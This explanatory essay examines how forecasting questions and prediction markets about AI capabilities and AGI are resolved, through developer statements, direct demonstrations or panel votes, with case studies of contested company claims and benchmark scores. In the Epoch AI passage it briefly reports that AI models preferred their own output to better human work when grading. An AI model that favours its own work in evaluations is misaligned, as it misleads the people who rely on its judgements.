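# Developer statement, direct demonstration or panel vote: how forecasting questions about AI capabilities are resolved

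## Who decides whether an AI system can do what was forecast?

A forecasting question is a question about the future that is precise enough for people to assign probabilities to its answers and later check how accurate they were. "Will an AI system score at least 90% on this exam before 1 January 2030?" comes much closer to meeting this standard than "Will AI become powerful?", which is too vague because two sensible people could look at the same world in 2035 and answer it differently. Some of the best-known forecasting questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with broadly human-level abilities, and people who argue about the pace of AI often cite forecasters' dates for it.

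The person who writes a forecasting question also writes its resolution criteria, the conditions that decide the answer. A resolver (a person, a panel, a website's staff or a voting system) later applies them and issues the official ruling, called the resolution. This job is often almost clerical. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus offers as a model the question of whether Brent crude oil will top $140 a barrel by a certain month, which anyone with a price chart can settle.

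AI capabilities have no standard public record, as prices do, that can settle a forecasting question. No public office certifies that a machine can hold a conversation or follow assembly instructions, nobody may have run the test that would show it, and the people who know most about a system are usually the people selling it. A question's author can rely on a developer statement, which is a public claim by the system's makers about what it can do. The author can also ask for a direct demonstration that outsiders can observe or check, or appoint a small panel to vote.

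### What hangs on the ruling

Metaculus users state their probabilities directly, and the site combines them into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once a yes-or-no question is resolved, the site calculates a baseline score of 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the answer the resolver declares correct. A forecast of 50% scores zero either way. A forecast of 80% for Yes earns about 68 points if the ruling is Yes and loses about 132 if it is No, so a wrong ruling changes that forecaster's score by 200 points. On a question about *when* something will happen, forecasters spread their probability across possible dates, and the score depends on how much they put near the resolver's date.

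Prediction markets use prices instead. A trader might pay 30 cents for a share that returns a dollar if the ruling is Yes and nothing if it is No, and the current price serves as a rough probability. Manifold uses play money. Polymarket, where traders use cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, use real money. Two people can also bet directly with each other. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, which requires it to convince human judges that it is a person by exchanging messages with them. The creator of Manifold's *AGI When?* still refers traders to that bet for a way to run the test.

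Who resolves a forecasting question depends on the platform. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a public question. On Manifold, the person who opened the market usually resolves it and can write almost any rule. The creator of Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* promised not to trade, and promised that if no clear result arrived, the market would pay out according to the creator's own estimate of whether an existing AI could have done it. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* required either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, both AI researchers, to acknowledge the success. The creator of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* borrowed a Metaculus question but added that "industry experts" had to agree. One would-be trader refused those terms, objecting that industry experts are biased and that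 a scientific test should decide.

Forecasters earn points or money by predicting how a question will be resolved, which usually, but not always, matches what happens in the world. Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), complained that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". "Gaming" seems too strong for Metaculus, at least as a matter of policy. Its administrators commit to following the written text wherever they can, and they compare the criteria to a legal contract, because two careful readers should know they are predicting the same thing. If the text doesn't settle a question, they can leave it unscored. Even so, a resolution that follows the text can differ from what forecasters thought they were predicting.

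### The general-AI question on Metaculus

About 1,900 people have given Metaculus their forecasts on "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To count as general, a system has to manage four things, all of which at least some humans can do:

1. It must pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which the judges can send text, images and audio and have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
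2. Given suitable robotic hardware and human-readable instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or the equivalent.
3. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many fields, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled.
4. It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS, a second Hendrycks dataset, with only its first answer to each problem counting.

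The third requirement used to be stricter. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that mirrors the question and resolves by the same criteria, has a version that also requires the system to reach 75% in every subject. The copy of the live question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, from 26 February 2026, requires only the average score. So the criteria changed while people were forecasting on them, and traders on Manifold now read a stricter text than the one on Metaculus.

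Even after a public demonstration, resolving the question takes a fair amount of judgement. One demonstration is enough for the conversation and for the model car, and in both cases a "sufficiently similar" one will do, but somebody has to decide whether it is similar enough. The administrators must also judge the Turing test to be well designed.

The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress and identify objects while it builds the car. This condition is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs, each good at one task, under a single product name. It matters because companies tend to announce achievements together. In September 2026, within days of public claims that its new GPT-6 Astra model had brought AGI, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question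 about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that the proof came from a more capable internal model, and that Astra formalized and verified it. Under the "unified" condition, the two models' abilities would not count as those of one system.

Then comes the provision that makes this question so useful a case, the Metaculus clause. Resolution can come in any of three ways, whichever happens first:

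- "direct demonstration of such a system achieving ALL of the above criteria";
- a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can satisfy them;
- a majority vote of a special committee, which consists of the question's author and two AI experts whom he picks in good faith for this one purpose.

A statement, a demonstration or a vote is enough on its own to resolve the question, so it ends on the earliest date that any of the three would suffice. The least demanding route will therefore tend to matter most, and a company can claim that its system can build the model Ferrari sooner than it can demonstrate this. The requirement that a statement be "credible" is meant to limit that advantage. The clause does not name anyone to judge credibility, but only administrators can resolve a Metaculus question, so in practice they must decide.

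### Which day counts

Forecasters are trying to predict the date on which someone first describes the winning system and its capabilities in a talk, press release, paper or other report open to the general public, not the date of the ruling.

Suppose a company publishes a paper about a new system in March. In September its developers state that the system can do all four tasks, and in October the Metaculus administrators accept the statement. The question resolves to March. A forecaster who had put most of the probability on the autumn gets a poor score, although nobody could have known in March that the criteria had been met. As with date questions on the site generally, forecasters predict when the criteria were met and may be scored much later, once the evidence is conclusive. Administrators can also move a question's closing time to an earlier date, so that nobody earns points for predicting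 an outcome that was already settled.

The rule refers to the day on which the system *and its capabilities* became public, but it does not specify how complete the description has to be. If the March paper covered programming and exam results but left out robotics, March might be too early, and September would fit the rule better.

Under the rule, the recorded date can also be later than the date a system first existed. The forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* notes that the forecasts are for when such systems become publicly known. If a company ran a qualifying system in private for a year, the answer would not reflect that year. OpenAI's internal mathematics model suggests that this is a practical concern.

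### Where the forecasts stand

The general-AI question has an older and easier relative on the same site. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 with tasks that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- pass a Turing test of the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for conversational programs;
- score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret;
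- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours' worth of play.

Here too a single unified system has to do everything.

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026. For the weakly general system, Metaculus then showed a median of 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For the general system the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The medians had moved a long way in a short time:

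| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI (median) | General AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | not recorded | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In June 2026 the Metaculus forecast for the general system was still 2033, and it moved more than two years earlier within months. The forecast for the weakly general system moved eight months later and then earlier again. Earlier swings were larger. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the median for the weakly general system was 2050 in early 2020, later October 2042, and about a year after that January 2026. That month passed without the question being resolved.

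Each of these median dates reflects both how capable forecasters expect AI to become and, to an unknown extent, whether they expect anyone to demonstrate or vouch for the required abilities. One trader on Manifold's "weak AGI" market bet on No, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system condition. A leading AI company has little commercial reason to test its best model on a 1980s video game with a cap on playing time. If nobody runs that test, and no developer vouches that its model could pass, the question can stay open however capable the models become.

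### What a source reports and what is true

In its FAQ, Metaculus distinguishes two kinds of question that name a source. A source-tracking question asks what a particular body will say or do. The site's example is the number of electoral votes a US presidential candidate wins "according to the Electoral College", where the College's count determines the result and so can't be wrong about it. A truth-tracking question asks what is true and accepts a source as a good enough approximation, as with the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States in 2021 according to the CDC, the federal public health agency. The actual number of deaths doesn't depend on the agency's count.

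If a source closes down or becomes inadequate, the administrators replace it with an equivalent by default, which makes sense only if the source was standing in for the truth. An author who wants the question to depend on that one source has to say so, for instance by stating that the question tracks its publications regardless of anyone else's. Metaculus concedes that it is often unclear whether an author meant to ask about the truth or about what the source publishes.

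Some AI questions are source-tracking. "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?" resolved No, and nobody had to examine GPT-5 to find that out. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim during that year to have developed AGI, which was a forecast about what labs would announce as much as about what their systems could do.

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Suppose that a month earlier forecasters had been asked whether OpenAI's president would say by the end of the year that AGI was here, and whether a single OpenAI system would be able to do the four Metaculus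 tasks by then. Brockman's remark would more or less settle the first question as Yes, but it would do almost nothing to settle the second, because it doesn't show whether Astra could put together a model Ferrari.

A company may have a qualifying system without saying so, or claim to have one when it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that a company will have a qualifying system by a certain date. If it has one, there is a 70% chance that it will say so; if it does not, there is a 10% chance that it will say so anyway. The probability of a statement is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 34%. Although this is close to 40%, the company's statement or silence would misrepresent whether the system exists in 18% of cases. In 12% the system exists and the company does not say so, and in 6% the company claims a system it does not have.

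A system might also do all four tasks in the Metaculus criteria and still not be what most people mean by AGI. Manifold has a market on this possibility. It resolves Yes if, when the Metaculus question resolves, the market's creator finds it absurd to call the responsible system AGI, and No if the creator is comfortable with the label. The creator worries that a rigid system that cannot develop new abilities of its own might still satisfy the Metaculus criteria. One person's feelings are an unreliable measure, but the market makes sense only if the Metaculus question can resolve without AGI having arrived.

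The developer route in the Metaculus clause can be read in two ways. On one reading, the statement is evidence about the system. The word "credible" supports this reading, as does the question's title, which is about a system rather than an announcement. If the evidence was later discredited, Metaculus could change the ruling, since its policy permits this when a resolution turns out to have been an error. On the other reading, a credible statement is one of three listed events, any of which ends the question, and "whichever comes first" fits this reading better. The first reading seems more natural, but the clause does not rule out the second, so two forecasters who read it differently are predicting different things under the same title.

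## When is a developer's statement enough?

The Metaculus clause accepts a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can satisfy the question's criteria. It doesn't define "developers", "confident" or "credible", or specify whether anyone outside the company must be able to use the system.

### What the words require

"Developers" could mean the company that built the system or the people who work there. A press release clearly counts as a company statement, but a post by one engineer or a remark by an executive who claims to speak only for himself is harder to classify. Jensen Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived is easier to classify. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Supplying chips doesn't make Nvidia the developer,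 so Huang's opinion couldn't resolve the question as a developer statement.

"Confident" describes how the speaker talks, which may have little to do with what the speaker knows. "Our system passes all four tests" would presumably be enough, while "we expect it to pass" presumably wouldn't. But the system only has to be *able* to satisfy the criteria, and the robotics requirement, in Manifold's copy of the text, applies to a system "equipped with appropriate actuators". The wording therefore allows a developer that owns no suitable robot to assert confidently that its system would assemble the Ferrari if somebody supplied the robot. An administrator might still reject the statement as not credible because the developer was guessing.

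The statement also has to address the question's specific criteria, so an announcement of "AGI" isn't enough. Metaculus administrators would probably accept a claim that covered the same four tasks under other names, since companies don't write press releases to match the question's wording. They would be less likely to accept separate results from different versions of the model, such as an exam score in March, a programming score in June and a robot video in October, because the "unified" condition rules out that sort of bundle.

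The clause does not require the system to be on sale. An "existing" system may be one that only its makers have run, like the model behind OpenAI's 2025 Math Olympiad announcement. Even a released product may differ from the system the company describes. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the public version refuses advanced security tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits (programs that show a flaw can be attacked). A customer who tried to check the company's claims about hacking would therefore be refused.

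The administrators still have to judge whether the statement is "credible". They could reasonably ask whether the company described its test, which version and settings it used, whether an outsider could repeat the test, and how its earlier claims turned out. A difference in settings alone can change the ruling. The AGI Society recorded two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up of ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Both figures are accurate, so if a question had a threshold of 90%, a developer could truthfully report that Astra had passed it, while a resolver who looked only at the standard set-up would rule that it had not.

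### Markets on the announcement itself

Some markets resolve on whether a company makes a claim, so the resolver doesn't have to judge whether the claim is credible. Polymarket ran one that would resolve Yes if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announced by 31 December 2025 that it had created an AGI, according to the rules shown on Struct, a site that displays the market's trades. The resolver would look first to official information from OpenAI, but could also use a consensus of credible reporting. Traders exchanged about $358,000 on the market, and near the end they valued a Yes share at a tenth of a cent.

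Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing in a cryptocurrency wallet app, gives Kalshi's rule for its market on any company. The company must officially announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Descriptions of a system as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" or "toward AGI" don't count unless the company also makes the explicit claim. A private company qualifies only if outsiders can verify its identity and at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its finances or profile. Without that last condition, a trader could win the bet by registering a company and announcing that it had achieved AGI.

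The resolver needs only the company's own statement, a filing with the US securities regulator or a report from one of about twenty news organizations, whether or not the announcement is true. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, Kalshi's market on OpenAI alone resolves Yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the end of 2029, and the only source is OpenAI.

The Information reported the earliest prices below in an undated article, apparently from late 2025. The two later sets come from copies of the Kalshi listings saved on 3 April and 8 June 2026.

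| Date | Event | Price as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenAI announces AGI in the following year (Kalshi and Polymarket) | 11–15% |
| April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 (Kalshi) | 15% |
| April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 (Kalshi) | 26% |
| April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 (Kalshi) | 44% |
| June 2026 | Any company announces AGI before 2029 (Kalshi) | 64% |
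| June 2026 | Any company announces AGI before 2030 (Kalshi) | 71% |
| June 2026 | Any company announces AGI before 2031 (Kalshi) | 73% |

In June 2026, Kalshi's traders gave a 73% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2031. In the same month, the Metaculus median for a system that can do all four tasks was February 2033, so forecasters there thought such a system would probably arrive after 2030. The two groups are made up of different people with different incentives, so I wouldn't read much into the exact size of the gap. But its direction makes sense, because a company can announce AGI even if its system can't do all four tasks, which include assembling a model car.

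### The "AGI era" as a test of the rules

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, and Greg Brockman came close enough to announcing AGI to test all of these rules. He told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

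News outlets reported the same briefing differently. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) said that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) said that OpenAI's president considered Astra to be AGI. A resolver who relied on "a consensus of credible reporting" would have had to choose between them.

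Under Kalshi's wording, the answer looks like No. Brockman gave a personal opinion, passed up an invitation to make it formal, and welcomed people to an era. None of this is an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI. A trader holding Yes shares could cite Fried's paraphrase, because Axios published it and is on Kalshi's list of sources, but the word "officially" makes that argument difficult. Polymarket's 2025 wording would have been harder to apply had it still been in force. The president of a company, speaking at its own press briefing, is surely an official representative, but the rule doesn't say whether a representative can announce something in a personal capacity.

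Brockman's remarks didn't satisfy the Metaculus clause either, because they weren't about the four tasks. The question was still open on Metaculus in early December 2026, after three months of talk about the AGI era, with an estimate of 15 April 2030.

In a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman praised Alan Turing for recognizing that "intelligent" had no clear definition and replacing it with a test. The Metaculus criteria also use a test to define "AGI". Announcement markets leave the term undefined, so the speaker can use it in any sense.

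### Why a claim can be informative

A company's statement may still be informative when the company has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the classic paper on cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send and that the listener can't check.

Suppose a system's capability lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The company knows the true level and wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too high, while the public wants an accurate estimate. The public can't take exact numbers at face value, because a company at 50 would then report 60. But it can believe a vaguer statement if the company's only options are "below 30" and "above 30". People who hear "below 30" estimate 15, the middle of that range, and people who hear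 "above 30" estimate 65. A company at exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points away from both, so it has no preference. Companies below 30 do better with the low statement and companies above 30 do better with the high one, so both tell the truth.

In general, if the desired exaggeration is a fraction *b* of the whole scale, the company can credibly send at most *N* different messages, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. An exaggeration of 2 points allows five messages, and one of 10 points allows two. At 25 points or more, only one message remains, so the company would say the same thing whatever the truth was, and listeners should ignore it. The same is true of a company that always wants the public to think as highly of its system as possible. If "AGI" has no agreed test and nobody loses anything by claiming it, the announcement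 by itself should barely change anyone's mind.

By contrast, a seller whose claims can be checked may end up revealing its quality even when it is poor. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed this separately in 1981. For example, if four companies have systems that score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a test anyone can verify, and all four keep quiet, the public assumes each scored the average, 60. The company with 90 therefore gains by publishing. The average of the rest is then 50, so the company with 70 publishes too. That leaves an average of 40, so the company with 50 also publishes. Only the company with 30 stays silent, and the public can infer that its score is the lowest.

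The argument assumes that the public knows each company has a score and that publishing it is easy. Either assumption can fail for AI, but the inference is still useful. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most such work, so the missing score bore most directly on Brockman's claim. Someone applying Grossman and Milgrom's argument would suspect that the score was unimpressive. But OpenAI might have left it out because it thought the benchmark was out of date, and the omission doesn't cast doubt on the scores it did publish.

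Reputation can make a claim more credible even if nobody can check it when it is made, provided that the truth eventually comes out. Suppose a company would gain 10 units from a false claim now and lose 50 if people found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 5, so the company gains on average by lying. With a 40% chance, the expected loss is 20, so it doesn't. But a dishonest speaker may tell the truth for years in order to be believed when the stakes are high, as Sobel argued in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). A long record of accurate benchmark scores is therefore weaker support for an announcement of AGI than for the next benchmark score. The stakes were high in September 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued, in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising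 money.

### How far a statement should move a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a qualifying system. As in the earlier example, the chance that the company will say so by a certain date is 70% if it has one and 10% if it doesn't.

The company then has a system and announces it in 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of cases, and announces a system it doesn't have in 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. It therefore makes a statement in 28% of cases, and the statement is true in 21 of every 28, so the forecaster should raise their belief that the system exists from 30% to 75%. The company stays silent in the other 72% of cases, including 9% in which it has a system, so after silence the forecaster should lower that belief to 9/72, or 12.5%.

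These results depend heavily on how the company behaves:

| Chance of a statement if it has the system | Chance of a statement if it doesn't | Belief after a statement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 15.5% |
| 70% | 2% | 94% | 11.6% |
| 30% | 10% | 56% | 25% |

The statement raises the probability a lot, from 30% to 75%, but a resolver who ruled Yes on every such statement would be wrong one time in four. For the resolver to be 90% sure, starting from the same 30%, a company that lacks the system would have to claim to have it only about 3% of the time. A precise claim that outsiders can soon test might meet that standard, but a vague claim about AGI almost certainly wouldn't.

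The last row describes a secretive company. Its silence lowers the forecaster's belief only from 30% to 25%, because it would probably have kept quiet in any case. Its statements are also less informative than those of the open company in the first row, because a larger share of them are false.

### How some claims turned out

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI had created with OpenAI's funding. No other model had passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test.

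Epoch AI offered several possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, and it had tested the model on an earlier version of the benchmark that had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version of o3 on its own benchmark, also said that the released o3 was a different model. OpenAI had mentioned in December that the top score came from heavy use of computing power, and its chart included a lower figure close to the one Epoch AI later found. So the announcement wasn't false. But if a question had asked when an AI system would first score 20% on FrontierMath, a resolver who accepted developer statements would have answered December 2024, while one who waited for an outside test of the public model would have left the question open in April 2025.

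The dispute over Astra's scores is similar. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers and benchmark creators warned that those scores relied on heavy prompt optimization, meaning careful tuning of the model's instructions.

OpenAI's claim about Erdős problems in October 2025 was wrong. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website that tracks them. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, which was still useful. Weil deleted the post.

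A senior person at the developer made the claim confidently, and a resolver in a hurry might well have found it credible. It was also easy to check, because it concerned named problems on a public list whose owner, Thomas Bloom, was paying attention. The correction came within days. If the claim had been that an internal model could hold a two-hour conversation without being recognized as an AI, no outsider would have been in a position to check it.

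A year later OpenAI made a much larger mathematical claim, and it held up far better. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts, about 0.4%, over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One day is too short to find every mistake in 722 papers, but many came with proofs that a computer can check, so readers can verify those without trusting the company.

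Anyone could inspect the model's work, even though nobody outside OpenAI could use the model. This is a good argument for letting an unreleased system qualify when the task produces something that outsiders can examine, such as a proof or a program. The manuscripts are much weaker evidence of the model's reliability. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made reported progress on roughly one in eleven. To resolve a question that requires 90% accuracy, as two of the four Metaculus tasks do, we need to know about the failures as well as the successes.

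OpenAI's rating of Astra's hacking ability has also held up. Before the release, the company classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its safety framework. This roughly means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest simulated company network and concluded that they supported the rating.

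The rating had commercial drawbacks for OpenAI. Fried reported that the company slowed Astra's release for extra safety testing after determining that the model might reach this level, and that it limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. A company that delays and restricts its own product because of a claim probably believes it, although a product's reputation for being dangerously powerful can also attract customers. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era had no comparable drawbacks for the company.

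These episodes all involve one company and are too few to give an error rate. Still, the statements that held up best were specific enough for someone else to test, which is also why the Erdős claim was quickly refuted.

### When the developer keeps quiet

Companies often have capable systems for months before the public hears about them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. In 2026 OpenAI kept the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof internal, and Live Science reported that the company had abandoned the planned rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. The public knew that these two models existed but could learn little else about what they could do.

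A company may delay announcing a system to finish its safety tests, hide its progress from competitors or avoid the attention of regulators. For a question with a deadline, the delay can produce a false No. If a company has a qualifying system in November, the question closes in December and the company describes the system in February, the resolver will have correctly ruled No on the public evidence, even though the system existed before the deadline. The Metaculus general-AI question has less of this problem because it goes by the first public description, but its forecasters have to predict how long a company will keep a system secret as well as when it will build one.

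Sometimes a developer doesn't say whether its system would pass a test because it doesn't know. When the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed, it found that several had never been run on Astra. For the Turing test, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. A company can have a system that would pass a test it has never tried, especially when the test takes some setting up, as the model Ferrari test does by requiring a kit and a robot.

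## What counts as a direct demonstration?

If a company did get a robot to build the model Ferrari, it would probably release a film of it. Suppose the film lasts four minutes and ends with a robot arm fitting the last wheel. Outsiders would have more than the developer's word to go on, but a careful resolver would still have questions:

- Which system was it? The company should name the model, its version, its instructions and any supporting software. The same system also has to take the exams and hold the conversation.
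- Who chose the task? A company that picks the kit can pick one that suits its robot.
- Had the system seen the task before? A robot that has practised on one kit a thousand times may be unable to build another.
- How much time did it have, and which tools? Four minutes of film could come from three days of work.
- How many attempts did it make? If the robot succeeds one time in five, a company that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording at least one success.
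- Did anyone help? A person could have steered the arm remotely, handed it parts or restarted it after a mistake.
- Who decided that it had succeeded? The criteria ask for "satisfactory" assembly, and the company's own engineers may be easier to satisfy than a model-builder.
- Can anyone else repeat it?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar point about definitions of AGI. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort the system gets, and those choices largely determine whether a system counts as AGI.

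### From a company's video to a machine-checked proof

An outsider can answer more of these questions for some forms of demonstration than for others. The table lists the usual forms from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What outsiders can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company's video | Roughly what the performance looked like | Editing, failed attempts, practice, human help |
| Benchmark run by the developer | The tasks and scoring rule, if they are public | Settings, training on the questions, runs the developer didn't report |
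| Outside evaluator's run | The score, from someone with less to gain | Whether the evaluator got the best out of the system |
| Machine-checked proof | Every step of the result | Which system found it, with how much help, at what cost and after how many failures |

Videos rank last because they can give a false impression of what a system did. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to a person's speech and hand movements in real time. Google then told Bloomberg that it had used still frames and typed prompts. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt, then added that the robot couldn't yet do this autonomously. The Metaculus criteria require a robot to assemble the model car autonomously, and viewers can't tell from a video whether someone off camera is controlling the robot.

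A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring in advance, but it still matters who runs it. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), ran the tests themselves, and the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its own Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, along with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Differences in set-up could hardly explain a rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. But if a forecasting question had a threshold of 40%, Claude Fable 5.2 would pass by only 1.3 points, based on a developer's announcement about its own product. A resolver would want to know who ran the agents and whether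 the graders knew whose work they were grading.

ARC Prize counts a score as verified only if it has run the system itself on tasks it doesn't publish. It calls these tasks "semi-private" because a company's servers receive them whenever its model is tested. This rule settles who chose the tasks and who graded the answers, and it mostly settles whether the system had already seen the questions. It doesn't settle which supporting software is fair to use, so Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

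Some outside evaluators grade by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and compared the results with what it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. No model met the full standard on any task. A question about whether Fable 5.2 can do "the work of a researcher" could therefore resolve either way unless it specified whether the average score or meeting the full standard counts. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let them do the grading.

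A machine-checked proof requires the least trust in the developer. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write out a proof in enough detail for a small program to check every step. Anyone can download the file and rerun the check. About 45% of the papers OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A reader still has to confirm that the file doesn't add an unproved assumption and that the formal statement matches the announced theorem, since a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass. Both take much less work than checking the proof itself.

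But the Lean file shows only that the theorem is true. A mathematician might have supplied the main idea, the search might have been very expensive, and the company might have picked the problem because its model had already solved it. The file also may not identify the system that found the proof, as with the Navier–Stokes proof, which one OpenAI model found and another formalized. If a question asks whether an AI system will prove a theorem *without human help*, Lean can confirm that the theorem is proved, but the resolver has to rely on the developer's word that an AI system did it without help.

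There is also no Lean for a conversation or a model car. For those, somebody has to organize a test with people in it.

### The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a Turing test and reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness". The interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes. The interrogator knew that exactly one of them was human and then had to say which. If interrogators can't tell the difference, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time.

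Some of the AI systems received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators weren't just guessing.

| System | Persona? | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
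|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

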